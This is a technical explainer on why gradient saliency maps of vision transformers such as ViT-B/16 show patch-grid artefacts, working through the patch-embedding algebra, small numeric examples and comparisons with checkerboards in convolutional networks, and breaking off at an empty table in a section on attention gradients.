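# Why gradient saliency maps are hard to read on vision transformers

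## How the maps are made and what they look like on a vision transformer

A gradient saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change to that pixel would change a trained classifier's score for one class. Karen Simonyan and colleagues described the method in 2013 for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image in overlapping steps. People still use it to check what a classifier relies on, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "sheep" responds to the animal or to the grass around it.

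Vision transformers have taken over much of image recognition since 2020. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into equal, non-overlapping squares called patches and turns each patch into one vector, called a token. Gradient saliency maps of these networks tend to be hard to read because the grid of patch boundaries shows through, sometimes more clearly than the object, and textures appear that match nothing in the photograph. Researchers disagree about what causes these patterns and whether they can be used to learn anything true about the model.

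### The gradient and its variants

Let y be the score of the chosen class. Usually this is the logit, the raw number that the network computes before a softmax converts all the class scores into probabilities. Let x_i be one of the numbers that make up the image. The gradient saliency map is then

M_i = |∂y/∂x_i|

If the derivative at some pixel is 0.02, raising that pixel by a small amount δ raises the class score by about 0.02δ. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass, exact up to rounding. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a bright pixel is one whose change would move the score up or down.

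A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 224×224 image yields 150,528 derivatives for 50,176 pixels, and the map needs one number for each pixel. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) summed the absolute values over red, green and blue when comparing gradient maps of a transformer with those of a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. Other implementations take the largest of the three or their average. Taking absolute values before combining the channels matters more than the choice of sum or maximum, because adding signed derivatives lets a positive red derivative cancel a negative blue one, and the result measures only sensitivity to brightness.

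*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, rescaled every map so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest 1. This is a sensible way to compare methods whose raw values differ by orders of magnitude, but one extreme pixel pushes the rest of the map towards black.

Three relatives of the plain gradient come up constantly, and each makes one change to it.

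- **Input×gradient** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving x_i · ∂y/∂x_i.
- **SmoothGrad** adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′ (often plain black) to the real image, then multiplies by the difference x_i − x′_i.

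SmoothGrad, as Nishankar and colleagues describe it, averages signed gradients, so a derivative that changes sign between noisy copies shrinks towards zero. Input×gradient depends on where zero lies on the pixel scale. Like most people who work with these networks, Nishankar and colleagues first subtract the average colour of the ImageNet photo collection (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 1). A mid-grey pixel then has a value near zero, so input×gradient leaves it dark however sensitive the network is to it.

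### Sensitivity and attribution

The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Many people who look at a saliency map instead want to know the pixel's attribution, which is how much it contributed to the score the network actually gave. Sensitivity and attribution can differ completely, even for functions of a single number.

If y = 3x, the derivative at x = 0 is 3, so a gradient map would show x as bright, even though x contributes nothing to y, which is zero. The function y = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so a gradient map would show x as black, even though all of y is due to x. Both maps correctly show how sensitive y is to x, but they are wrong as attributions.

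Input×gradient gives the right contribution for the straight line (0 × 3 = 0) but the wrong one for the flat top (2 × 0 = 0). Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gets both right. On the flat-topped function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the rest, so its average is ½, and 2 × ½ gives the full score of 1. In general, the method's contributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. However, the contributions depend on the baseline, and no choice of baseline is uniquely right. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, because it averages derivatives. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it gives 3 for the straight line and about 0.02 for the flat top.

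Much of the argument over whether the patch grid is an artefact is about whether the map should show local sensitivity or attribution. Backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly, so a grid in a plain gradient map is part of the network's local sensitivity, and someone who wants to measure that has no obvious reason to remove it. Someone who wants an attribution may reasonably regard the grid as clutter. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an attribution method of the same name for vision transformers, explicitly aims to describe the transformation that the network applied to the image "rather than infinitesimal sensitivity".

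### An image's path through ViT-B/16

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020. The version that recurs in this literature is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "base" size and 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels. A 224×224 image divides into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers (*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, 2021).

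The network lists the 768 numbers of a patch in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix E, the patch embedding, to produce a token of another 768 numbers. The input and output have the same length only by coincidence in this model. With patches of 32 pixels, E would have to turn 3,072 numbers into 768. The network uses the same E for every patch, wherever it lies in the image, which matters for the maps.

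The network adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token to mark its place in the 14×14 grid. Without these embeddings, the layers that follow would treat the tokens as an unordered collection. The network also puts a class token, which belongs to no patch, in front of the others, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

These 197 vectors then pass through twelve blocks of the same design. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value as linear functions of each token. It takes the dot product of each query with each key, divides by √d (where d is the dimension of the queries and keys), and applies a softmax, so that each token gets a set of positive attention weights that add up to 1. The token's new content is the weighted average of all the values. Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 has twelve "heads" that do this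 in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

After the attention layer, a small network processes each token separately. It has two fully connected layers with a GELU between them, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The block applies LayerNorm before the attention layer and again before the small network. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the results by learned constants. Residual connections add the input of each part of the block to its output, so a token keeps its earlier content and accumulates changes.

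The final linear layer computes the class scores from the class token alone, so no gradient reaches the final patch tokens, as Nishankar and colleagues point out. A pixel can affect the scores only through the attention weights that mix patch tokens into the class token somewhere in the twelve blocks.

The backward pass starts from the class score y and goes back through the blocks, producing a vector of 768 numbers, the token gradient g_p, at the embedding of each patch p. The patch embedding layer then converts g_p into derivatives for the pixels of that patch. Neighbouring pixels therefore get their derivatives from the same token gradient unless a patch boundary separates them. A ResNet has no such boundaries because its first layer slides a 7×7 filter across the image two pixels at a time, and adjacent pixels share most of the windows they fall into.

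### Patterns that recur on vision transformers

The most conspicuous pattern is an abrupt change in brightness at the patch boundaries, every 16 pixels across and down, even where the photograph is smooth. Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, or along a path, as integrated gradients does, doesn't remove it. Maps from both methods show patch-grid artefacts in side-by-side ImageNet examples from Wróbel and colleagues. This is expected for SmoothGrad, because averaging over noisy copies of the image suppresses what varies between them, and the patch boundaries are in the same place in every copy.

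*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) compares a ViT-B/16 with two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, under the same protocol. All three were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object categories. Unlike a plain saliency map, each map in the paper is meant to show which parts of a training image influenced the prediction on a separate test image. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters for each of the two images, and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients to measure influence. A high cosine means that a training step on one image would also lower the loss on the other. The method then differentiates this cosine with respect to the training image's pixels and smooths the result over 20 noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad.

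The maps from the ViT-B/16 had a visible patchwise structure throughout, unlike those from the two ResNets. Bacha and George add that values often look uniform within a patch when the colour channels are combined. Their maps involve second derivatives of the network because the quantity they differentiate is itself built from gradients, so some features may not carry over to |∂y/∂x_i|. The patch boundaries probably do, because any derivative with respect to the pixels has to pass through the patch embedding.

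Their explanation is weaker than their observation. They attribute the squares to the patch embedding because, they say, gradients are "computed independently within each patch". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because attention makes the gradient at one patch depend on the content of all the others. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the embedding. A ViT-B/16 differs from a ResNet in its attention layers, its normalisation and many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the patch size or replace the embedding while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The only evidence is a row of example images, with no measure of how strong the squares are.

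The inside of a patch can be a uniform square or a repeating texture, where the same small arrangement of light and dark spots or stripes appears in patch after patch, brighter in some and fainter in others. Wróbel and colleagues describe grid-like patterns of this general sort as stable across inputs, meaning that they stay much the same when the photograph changes. This helps distinguish texture from content, because content such as the outline of a dog should disappear when the photograph no longer contains the dog.

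A repeated texture can be hard to see in a noisy map, but averaging the map's 196 patches into one 16×16 tile makes it easier to spot. Edges and details from the photograph fall at different places in different patches and largely cancel, while anything tied to a fixed position within the patch remains. Stripes or spots in the tile therefore indicate a repeated texture. If the tile is flat, no position within the patch is systematically brighter than another, though there may still be steps in brightness between patches.

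A map has patch-centred highlighting when the tile is bright in the middle and dark around the rim. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, summed the gradients of many vision transformers over 1,000 images and found that pixels at patch centres were more sensitive than those at the edges. The map of any one image may show the effect only faintly or not at all. Bacha and George instead report uniform patches, but they smoothed over 20 copies of a single image rather than summing over many images, so the two results need not conflict. Still, readers should not expect the inside of a patch to have one standard look.

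Some maps also contain isolated bright squares, each covering a single patch, that often have nothing to do with the object. The published evidence is mostly about other kinds of map. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) documented something similar in attention maps, which show how heavily the class token draws on each patch, and in maps of the size of the output tokens. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, a few patch tokens had abnormally large values. These tended to occur where a patch closely resembled its neighbours and so added little information, and they held little information about the pixels beneath them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a later reassessment, notes that the remaining patches have values too low to make out next to these outliers. The same thing happens in any map rescaled by its maximum when a few patches are much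 brighter than the rest.

These two papers do not address whether the patches that stand out in an attention map also stand out in the gradient. A patch can have a large attention weight even if small changes to its pixels hardly affect the score. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) comes somewhat closer to addressing this. It describes the maps of AttnLRP, a method that passes a quantity called relevance backwards through a transformer under special rules, as sparse and highly selective to specific patches, when ideally they would show the whole object. But it contrasts them with maps from its own variant, which also assigns relevance to the position embeddings, so the sparseness seems to depend at least partly on how the method assigns relevance. For plain gradients, the evidence that a few patches stand out is only indirect. Nishankar and colleagues found that saliency maps were more concentrated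 on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, which is consistent with a handful of bright patches but equally consistent with a bright centre in every patch.

The last pattern is visible only when two maps are compared. If the photograph shifts a few pixels to the side, a good map should shift by the same amount and otherwise stay the same, a property called equivariance. A patch grid interferes with this because its boundaries stay fixed while the photograph moves. A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves each patch's content intact into the next patch, so the network receives the same tokens as before, apart from position embeddings and the image border. A shift of 8 pixels changes every token, because every boundary now runs through what used to be the middle of a patch.

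Wróbel and colleagues show an example with small augmentations: a 5° rotation, a horizontal shift of 20 pixels (one and a quarter patches) and a vertical shift of 8 pixels (half a patch). They used DeiT-III-B/16, which has the same layout as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe. Maps from AttnLRP and from LeGrad, which uses gradients taken at the attention weights, highlighted different places before and after the augmentations. Neither method is a plain gradient, and because the image was also rotated, the change can't be attributed to the shift alone. The example makes it plausible that gradient saliency maps change in the same way, but it doesn't test this.

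### Squares with another cause

A heat map of a vision transformer can look blocky without having this problem. Many methods compute one value for each cell of a coarse grid and then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, which also produces squares. Grad-CAM, the best known of these methods, takes the feature maps (coarse grids of activations) from a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them up. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

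Nishankar and colleagues traced the squares in their Grad-CAM maps of Swin-B to this last step. Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention inside local windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which leaves a 7×7 grid at the last layer. Grad-CAM enlarges that grid 32 times to reach 224 pixels, and the edges of the squares coincide with the edges of the grid's cells. Swin's attention windows, which shift position from layer to layer, don't seem to be the cause, because two other networks in the benchmark, PVT-v2 and MaxViT, also end in a 7×7 grid and produced squares at least as strong without shifted windows. The patch grid also has little to do with the squares, since Swin starts from patches only 4 pixels wide and each 32-pixel square spans eight of them.

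Gradient maps of the same networks have a separate value for every pixel, so they do not show these blocks. On Swin, Nishankar and colleagues instead saw a finer texture aligned with the attention windows, though they describe this as an impression, not a measurement.

On ViT-B/16 the two kinds of square are much easier to confuse. To apply methods like Grad-CAM there, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discards the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14×14 grid. Enlarging that grid 16 times, to 224 pixels, produces squares that fall exactly on the patches, so the position of the edges doesn't reveal the cause. The inside of the squares is more informative. An enlarged map has only one independent value per patch, displayed as a flat square or a smooth ramp towards its neighbours, whereas a gradient map has 256. Judging by eye is still not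 fully reliable, because Bacha and George computed their maps pixel by pixel and got patches that often looked uniform. Doubtful cases require checking the numbers or finding out how the software made the picture.

Published comparisons often mix patch-resolution and pixel-resolution maps. For example, when Wróbel and colleagues compared their method with others, they enlarged the patch-resolution maps of LeGrad and Chefer-LRP, another relevance method, and showed them in the same rows as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which work at pixel resolution. The squares in the enlarged maps come from the resolution of the methods, so only the grid in the pixel-level maps needs further explanation.

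*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers have adapted Grad-CAM, found that they use the name for importance scores for patch tokens, attention maps read from the class token, and maps of activations. Some of the papers it examined did not make clear which internal quantity they had used, or what they had done with the class token before arranging the scores in a grid.

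Convolutional networks also produce regular gradient patterns, even though they have no patches. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) studied checkerboard artefacts in the gradients at the hidden layers of ResNets and other convolutional networks. It measured them by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values, and tried three ways of smoothing the backward pass. All three lowered the total variation at every layer, with the largest reduction in a ResNet-18 trained on tissue slides and the smallest in a ResNet-50. The pattern on a vision transformer is distinctive for its spacing, which on ViT-B/16 is 16 pixels, the side of a patch.

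## The view that the patch embedding makes the grid

The patch embedding, run in reverse, is the only step of the backward pass that turns derivatives for tokens into derivatives for pixels. The argument that the embedding makes the grid rests on a short piece of algebra. This algebra shows where the boundaries lie, but it only partly explains the texture inside the patches and does not explain why some patches are much brighter than others.

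### From token gradients to pixels

Let x_p stand for the 768 numbers in patch p, b for a learned constant vector, and pos_p for the position embedding. The token that enters the first block is

z_p = E x_p + b + pos_p

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) define the layer in essentially this way in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, but they write each patch as a row and put E to its right. With the patch as a column, E has one row for each of the token's 768 numbers and one column for each number in the patch.

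The score y depends on the pixels of patch p only through z_p, and neither b nor pos_p changes when the pixels do. The chain rule then gives

∂y/∂x_p = Eᵀ g_p

where g_p = ∂y/∂z_p is the token gradient and Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns exchanged.

Each row of E contains one weight for every number in the patch, so it can be displayed as a 16 × 16 pixel colour picture, called a filter. The product Eᵀ g_p multiplies each of the 768 filters by the matching entry of g_p and adds up the results, which gives the derivatives for the whole patch. The derivative at a single pixel i (strictly, for one of its three colours) is the dot product e_i · g_p, where e_i is the matching column of E.

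*Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) treats the layer as a 16×16 convolution with a stride of 16 pixels, which is equivalent to applying the same E to every patch. The gradient map therefore consists of 196 mixtures of the same filters, in proportions that differ from patch to patch.

For two neighbouring pixels i and j inside patch p, the derivatives differ by (e_i − e_j) · g_p. This difference is small if the filters are smooth, because neighbouring columns of E are then nearly equal. If i is instead at the right-hand edge of patch p and j is next to it at the left-hand edge of patch q, the derivatives are e_i · g_p and e_j · g_q. The layer does not force these values to agree, since they come from different token gradients, and e_i and e_j hold weights from opposite sides of the filters. Even if g_p and g_q were identical, there would still be a step at the border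 unless the mixed filter had the same value at both edges. If all the token gradients were identical, the map would be a single tile repeated 196 times.

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients keep the grid because E is the same for every image they average over. The average of Eᵀ g_p is Eᵀ times the average token gradient, so the result is still a mixture of the same filters with the same boundaries.

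However, the algebra alone doesn't fully explain the repeated textures. In ViT-B/16, E is a square matrix. If it is invertible, any 16×16 colour picture is a mixture of the filters, so using the same filters in every patch doesn't restrict what the patches can look like. A texture recurs only if a few mixtures dominate, either because E gives them much more weight than the rest or because the token gradients favour them in patch after patch. Larger patches do impose a hard limit. ViT-L/32, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, turns the 3,072 numbers in each patch into a token of 1,024, so the pictures that can appear inside a patch span at most a third of the possible dimensions.

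### A four-pixel example

In a simple example, the image is grey and one pixel high, each patch is four pixels wide, and each token has two numbers. The first filter has its largest weights in the middle, and the second is an edge detector, with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right. The rest of the network produces a token gradient of (1, 0.5) for the first patch and (0.2, −0.1) for the second.

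| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second filter | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Derivatives in patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Derivatives in patch 2 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The third pixel of the first patch, for example, gets 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1.

At the border the derivative drops from 0.3 to 0.06, a factor of five, whatever the photograph shows there. The derivative falls further within the first patch, from 1.1 to 0.3. The grid is visible because steps like the one at the border occur at every patch border and line up, while edges inside the patches vary with the mixture.

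Two patches can share all their filters and still show different textures. Both patches here are brighter in the middle than at the ends, because both filters have their largest weights there, but one peaks at the third pixel and the other at the second. The second patch is an exact mirror image of the first at one fifth of the strength, because its token gradient is one fifth as long and has the opposite sign in its second entry.

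The fivefold difference in overall strength comes from the token gradients alone. The reason real token gradients differ in size has to be found in the attention and normalisation layers, not in the embedding.

### The average pattern inside a patch

A single patch is a poor guide to what E contributes, because its token gradient depends on the image. Averaging over many images removes most of that dependence. The squared derivative is the easiest quantity to average, since

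(e_i · g)² = e_iᵀ g gᵀ e_i

and e_i is the same for every image. If C is the average of g gᵀ, the mean squared gradient at pixel i is

e_iᵀ C e_i

A colour pixel has three such terms to add, one for each channel. A saliency map displays absolute values rather than squares, but the two pictures have nearly the same shape if the derivatives at each pixel roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. In that case, their mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their mean square.

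C describes how large the token gradients are and which directions they tend to point in. If C is the same for every patch, then e_iᵀ C e_i depends only on where pixel i lies within its patch, and the average map repeats every 16 pixels. If C differs between patches only by a scale factor, the repeating pattern keeps its shape but varies in brightness. That would happen if patches near the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject, had larger token gradients than patches in the corners.

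The formula is simplest when the token gradients are equally large on average in every direction, so that C is a constant c times the identity matrix. The mean squared gradient at pixel i is then c times the squared length of e_i, so pixels with longer columns are brighter on average in the saliency map. If the columns at the centre of the patch are longer than those at the rim, the map highlights the centre of each patch.

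In the four-pixel example, the two middle columns have length 1 and the two outer ones about 0.28. The two token gradients given above yield root-mean-square derivatives of about 0.08, 0.39, 0.78 and 0.21 across the patch. These values are asymmetrical because there are only two samples, and the stronger gradient has a positive second entry. If mirrored gradients were equally common, the values would be 0.16, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.16, so the patch would be symmetrical and brightest in the middle.

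The direction of the token gradients also matters, not just column length. If every token gradient pointed in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the derivatives would be −0.04, 0, 0.96 and 0.28. The second pixel would be black even though its column is as long as the third pixel's, and the fourth would be visible even though its column is short. So column lengths would predict the average tile only to the extent that the token gradients are spread over many directions, and nobody should expect a trained network to spread them evenly.

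Training must also produce any bright centre that does come from the columns. A network usually starts with independent random weights of equal variance. With 768 such weights in each column, column lengths vary by only two or three per cent, so the average tile of an untrained network should be almost flat. The untrained network's filters are also random noise, so neighbouring pixels within a patch differ as much as pixels on either side of a border. Any grid therefore has to come from differences in brightness between whole patches.

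### What trained filters look like

That the central columns are longer is a prediction, and the published evidence on filters bears on it only indirectly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues show the main principal components of the filters in a trained ViT-L/32, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. They describe these as plausible basis functions for a low-dimensional representation of the fine structure within a patch. This supports the idea that a few structured patterns dominate E, which is necessary for a repeated texture. It doesn't show how much weight each pixel carries, because principal components summarise the shapes of the filters, not the lengths of the columns.

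*Patches Are All You Need?* (Trockman and Kolter, 2022) shows all the filters from two versions of ConvMixer, one with 14-pixel patches and one with 7-pixel patches. ConvMixer cuts the image into patches as a vision transformer does, but then uses convolutions instead of attention. Many of the filters resemble Gabor functions, which are stripes that fade away from a centre. Others are blobs of colour or rough edge detectors, and some look like noise. Trockman and Kolter warn against reading much into the pictures.

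Gabor-like filters would make the central columns longer if most of them were centred on the patch, because their weights would shrink towards the edge. Filters centred at many different places would even out the column lengths. It is hard to tell which is the case by looking at a page of small pictures of the filters.

The closest thing to a per-pixel measurement comes from a modified vision transformer. Kumar, Dehghani and Houlsby (2023), in *Dual PatchNorm*, added one LayerNorm before the patch embedding and another after it to improve accuracy. The first works directly on the patch's pixel values, and its learned scale for value i, γ_i, is the same for every patch. The learned scales were larger at the centre and corners of the patch in both models that Kumar and colleagues examined, a very small one trained on ImageNet and a large one trained on a private collection of four billion images.

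With this extra layer, pixel i enters the token through γ_i e_i instead of e_i, so a larger scale makes the pixel brighter in the saliency map if e_i stays the same. But doubling γ_i and halving e_i would leave the network's output unchanged, so the length of the product can't be worked out from the scales alone. An ordinary vision transformer also has no such layer, so the scales don't show what it learns. They are still some evidence that training gives pixels unequal weight depending on their position in the patch, and that the centre is one of the positions that get more.

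The corners fit less well. If the product γ_i e_i follows the scales, the average map should have a bright spot in the middle of each patch and another at every crossing of the grid lines, where the corners of four patches meet, so the highlighting would not be simply patch-centred.

Deng and Zhou found that pixels at patch centres are more sensitive across many vision transformers, which is the pattern longer central columns would produce. This doesn't establish that the columns are longer, because sensitivity summed over images depends on both E and the token gradients. Anyone with a released model can easily separate the two by computing the 768 column lengths from E alone and comparing them with the average tile of the gradient map. If the lengths were equal across the patch, the bright centres would have to come from the directions in which the token gradients tend to point.

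### Independence and uniformity within a patch

Bacha and George attributed the squares in their maps to the patch embedding. They wrote that gradients are computed independently within each patch, and that this limits the map's effective resolution to the patch size, so values often appear uniform within a patch.

The claim of independence holds only for the last step of the backward pass. Given g_p, one can compute the derivatives in patch p without knowing the other patches, but g_p itself depends on the whole image. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes the same division in the forward pass, where the pixels of a patch always go through the network together as one token, and information from outside the patch can reach that token only through attention. If someone painted over a dog's head, the derivatives in a patch on its tail could change even though the tail's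 pixels had not, because the attention layers would produce a different g_p.

Bacha and George also reasoned that the embedding limits the map's effective resolution to the size of a patch, which would explain why their patches often looked uniform. The equation does not imply this, because Eᵀ g_p contains a separate value for every pixel and colour in the patch. Those values are equal only if e_i · g_p is the same for every i. In the four-pixel example, this happens only when the token gradient is zero. For any other gradient, equal derivatives at the two ends require the second entry of g_p to be zero, which makes the middle four times as bright as the ends.

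A patch can still look uniform in practice, perhaps because the token gradient mostly picks out nearly flat filters, which respond to the patch's average colour. Large differences in brightness between patches could also hide the detail inside them, especially in a small printed figure. Either explanation would make Bacha and George's observation correct for their images, but their reasoning about resolution would still be wrong.

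Their maps also have a slightly different formula, because they differentiate a comparison between two parameter gradients and not a class score. The gradient of the loss with respect to E is the sum over patches of g_p x_pᵀ, with g_p now the token gradient of the loss. This contains the pixel values directly, as well as through the tokens. If E is among the parameters compared, the derivative for patch p of the training image is

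Eᵀ h_p + Vᵀ g_p

Here h_p is the derivative of the cosine with respect to the patch's token, and V is the cosine's derivative with respect to the training image's loss gradient for E. V has the same shape as E and is the same for every patch, so it does not move the boundaries. But its rows are blends of patches from the two images being compared, so V adds a second set of filters that changes with every pair of images.

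This second term may not be small. Kumar and colleagues measured the loss gradient at each layer while training an ordinary ViT-B/16, and found that it was disproportionately large at the patch embedding. A cosine computed over all the parameters could therefore depend heavily on E, so the maps are good evidence of where the squares are but poor evidence of what an ordinary gradient map contains inside them.

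### Checkerboards in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks were an earlier case in which a layer's geometry showed up in the gradient. Many of them shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, in which the filter moves two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the resulting checkerboards, gives a small example. It applies a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16×16 image of ones, using a stride of two, and adds up the outputs. The derivative of the sum is 1 at three pixels of every 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth, so the gradient shows a regular pattern although the image is uniform.

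This is a small example of Eᵀ g_p. The filter is as wide as its stride, so the blocks are non-overlapping patches. E has one row, and every token gradient equals 1. The choice of display can also matter a lot, since a map of absolute values would be flat here.

The filters in a real ResNet are usually wider than their stride, so the blocks overlap, but the coverage is still uneven. When a 3×3 filter moves in steps of two, one pixel out of every four is multiplied by a single filter weight, two are multiplied by two weights each, and one is multiplied by four. The pattern repeats every two pixels.

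Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies. One replaces each strided convolution after the first with a trained substitute, which consists of two ordinary convolutions with a smooth downsampling step between them. Another changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. It averages the gradient at each strided layer over four copies shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. The third makes the same shifts in the forward pass, which also changes the predictions.

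They judged the maps by total variation, after rescaling them so that overall strength wouldn't affect the result. For plain gradients, averaged over the hidden layers of four networks, total variation fell by 12.6% with the substitute layers, 19.5% with the altered backward pass and 21.8% with the altered forward pass. These figures support the diagnosis, but not very specifically, because almost any blurring lowers total variation, whether or not the detail it removes is a checkerboard. Most of the variation also remained in every case.

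On ImageNet, the substitute layers lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.29% to 73.12%, while the altered forward pass lowered it to 53.25%.

A further test suggests that the checkerboard may not have been only noise. Herdt and colleagues deleted pixels in the order ranked by maps from DeepLift, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline image. They measured how quickly the class score fell, with a lower result meaning a better ranking. Averaged over the ImageNet networks, the result was 16.2% higher, and so worse, for maps made with the altered backward pass than for the original maps. They suggest that strided convolution makes some pixels affect the original network's output more than others. If so, the smoother map is easier to read but represents the model less accurately.

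These measurements all concern hidden layers. At the input, the example maps for a ResNet-34 looked smooth, even though maps from its deeper layers had a strong checkerboard. The two kinds of network may differ because of where their strided layers are. In a ResNet, the gradient from a deep strided layer passes through more overlapping convolutions before it reaches the pixels, and they blend its pattern. A vision transformer's only long stride, of 16 pixels, is in the first layer, so the backward pass has no later step that could smooth the gradient.

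### What should change with the embedding

If the embedding makes the grid, changing the embedding should change the grid in ways that follow from the equation. The spacing should match the patch size regardless of the image's contents. If every pixel is its own token, there should be no patch grid. ConvMixer should show a grid as clearly as a vision transformer does, because its first layer is a convolution whose filter width equals its stride. Its lack of attention should not affect where the boundaries fall.

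A cleaner test than comparing a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet would change only the patch embedding and hold the attention and normalisation layers fixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MSPE*, built models that would allow this test, though their aim was to let a vision transformer accept images of any size. They froze the rest of the network and trained only a set of patch embeddings whose filters resize to suit the image. An image 112 pixels wide gets patches of 8 pixels instead of 16 and still yields a 14×14 grid of tokens. Their ViT-B classified such images with 83.75% accuracy, against 85.10% at the original 224 pixels, so the frozen layers evidently still work with the new tokens. Gradient maps of this model should have boundaries every 8 pixels for the smaller images and every 16 for the larger ones.

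Some vision transformers, such as PVT v2, use overlapping patches. Liu and colleagues explain that the filter in such a model is wider than its stride, so a pixel near the edge of one patch also lies inside the next. The pixel's derivative is a sum over every patch p that contains it. Each term is the dot product of g_p with the column of E for the pixel's place in that patch.

In the four-pixel example, moving the same filters two pixels at a time adds a patch that covers the last two pixels of the first patch and the first two of the second. If its token gradient is halfway between theirs, at (0.6, 0.2), its four derivatives are 0.08, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.16. Before, the derivatives on either side of the old border were 0.3 and 0.06. Adding the extra patch removes this step, because the two values become 0.3 + 0.36 and 0.06 + 0.60, which are both 0.66.

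The exact match depends on the numbers chosen, but overlap generally weakens the average pattern. The squared column lengths in the example are 0.08, 1, 1 and 0.08. With a stride of two, every pixel away from the ends of the strip is at the edge of one patch and in the middle of another, so each gets 0.08 + 1 = 1.08. If the token gradients favour no direction and are unrelated between patches, the average tile is flat and the patch-centred highlighting disappears. With other filters and strides, the sums would be less even, leaving a weaker pattern that would repeat at the spacing of the stride, not the width of the filter.

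A convolutional stem goes further in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues describe the version that Tete Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2021, which replaces the single linear embedding with a few 3×3 convolutions, each with a stride of two. Four such layers reduce the image by a factor of 16, as the ordinary embedding does, but each token draws on a square 31 pixels wide. Neighbouring squares overlap by 15 pixels, so no sharp boundary separates one token's pixels from the next token's.

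The stem also has nonlinear functions between its layers, so the mapping from token gradients back to pixels depends on the image instead of being multiplication by a fixed Eᵀ. Abrupt steps every 16 pixels should therefore disappear, and any texture that is the same in every image should weaken. The strides would still cover the pixels unevenly, as they do in a ResNet, so a faint regular pattern could remain at spacings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels.

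## The view that attention and normalisation distort the gradient

The patch embedding fixes where the boundaries fall, but most of the difference in brightness between neighbouring patches comes from the token gradients, which the attention and normalisation layers shape during backpropagation from the class score. Some researchers argue that these layers also make the gradient unreliable as an explanation, because they break a link between derivatives and contributions that holds in older networks. They have proposed a fix, and tests of it give some idea of how much of the problem these layers cause.

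### What sets a token gradient

In one attention head, a token with query q draws on the other tokens with attention weights a_j. Its output is

o = Σ a_j v_j

where v_j is the value of token j. Let u = ∂y/∂o be the gradient that arrives from the later layers. Token j can affect the output through its value or through its key. A change in the value enters the output scaled by a_j, so

∂y/∂v_j = a_j u

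The key k_j acts on the attention weights. The softmax computes them from the scores s_j = q·k_j/√d, and raising s_j raises a_j at the expense of all the other weights. The derivative of a_k with respect to s_j is a_j(1 − a_j) when k is j, and −a_k a_j otherwise. Multiplying each of these by v_k and adding them up gives

∂o/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − o)

so a higher score for token j pulls the output towards v_j. The gradient at the key is then

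∂y/∂k_j = a_j [u·(v_j − o)] q/√d

The attending token has a route of its own, because its query affects every score at once:

∂y/∂q = Σ a_j [u·(v_j − o)] k_j/√d

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) derives the same three expressions for language models, using the training loss instead of the class score.

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 0 and 2. The output is 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8.

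| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
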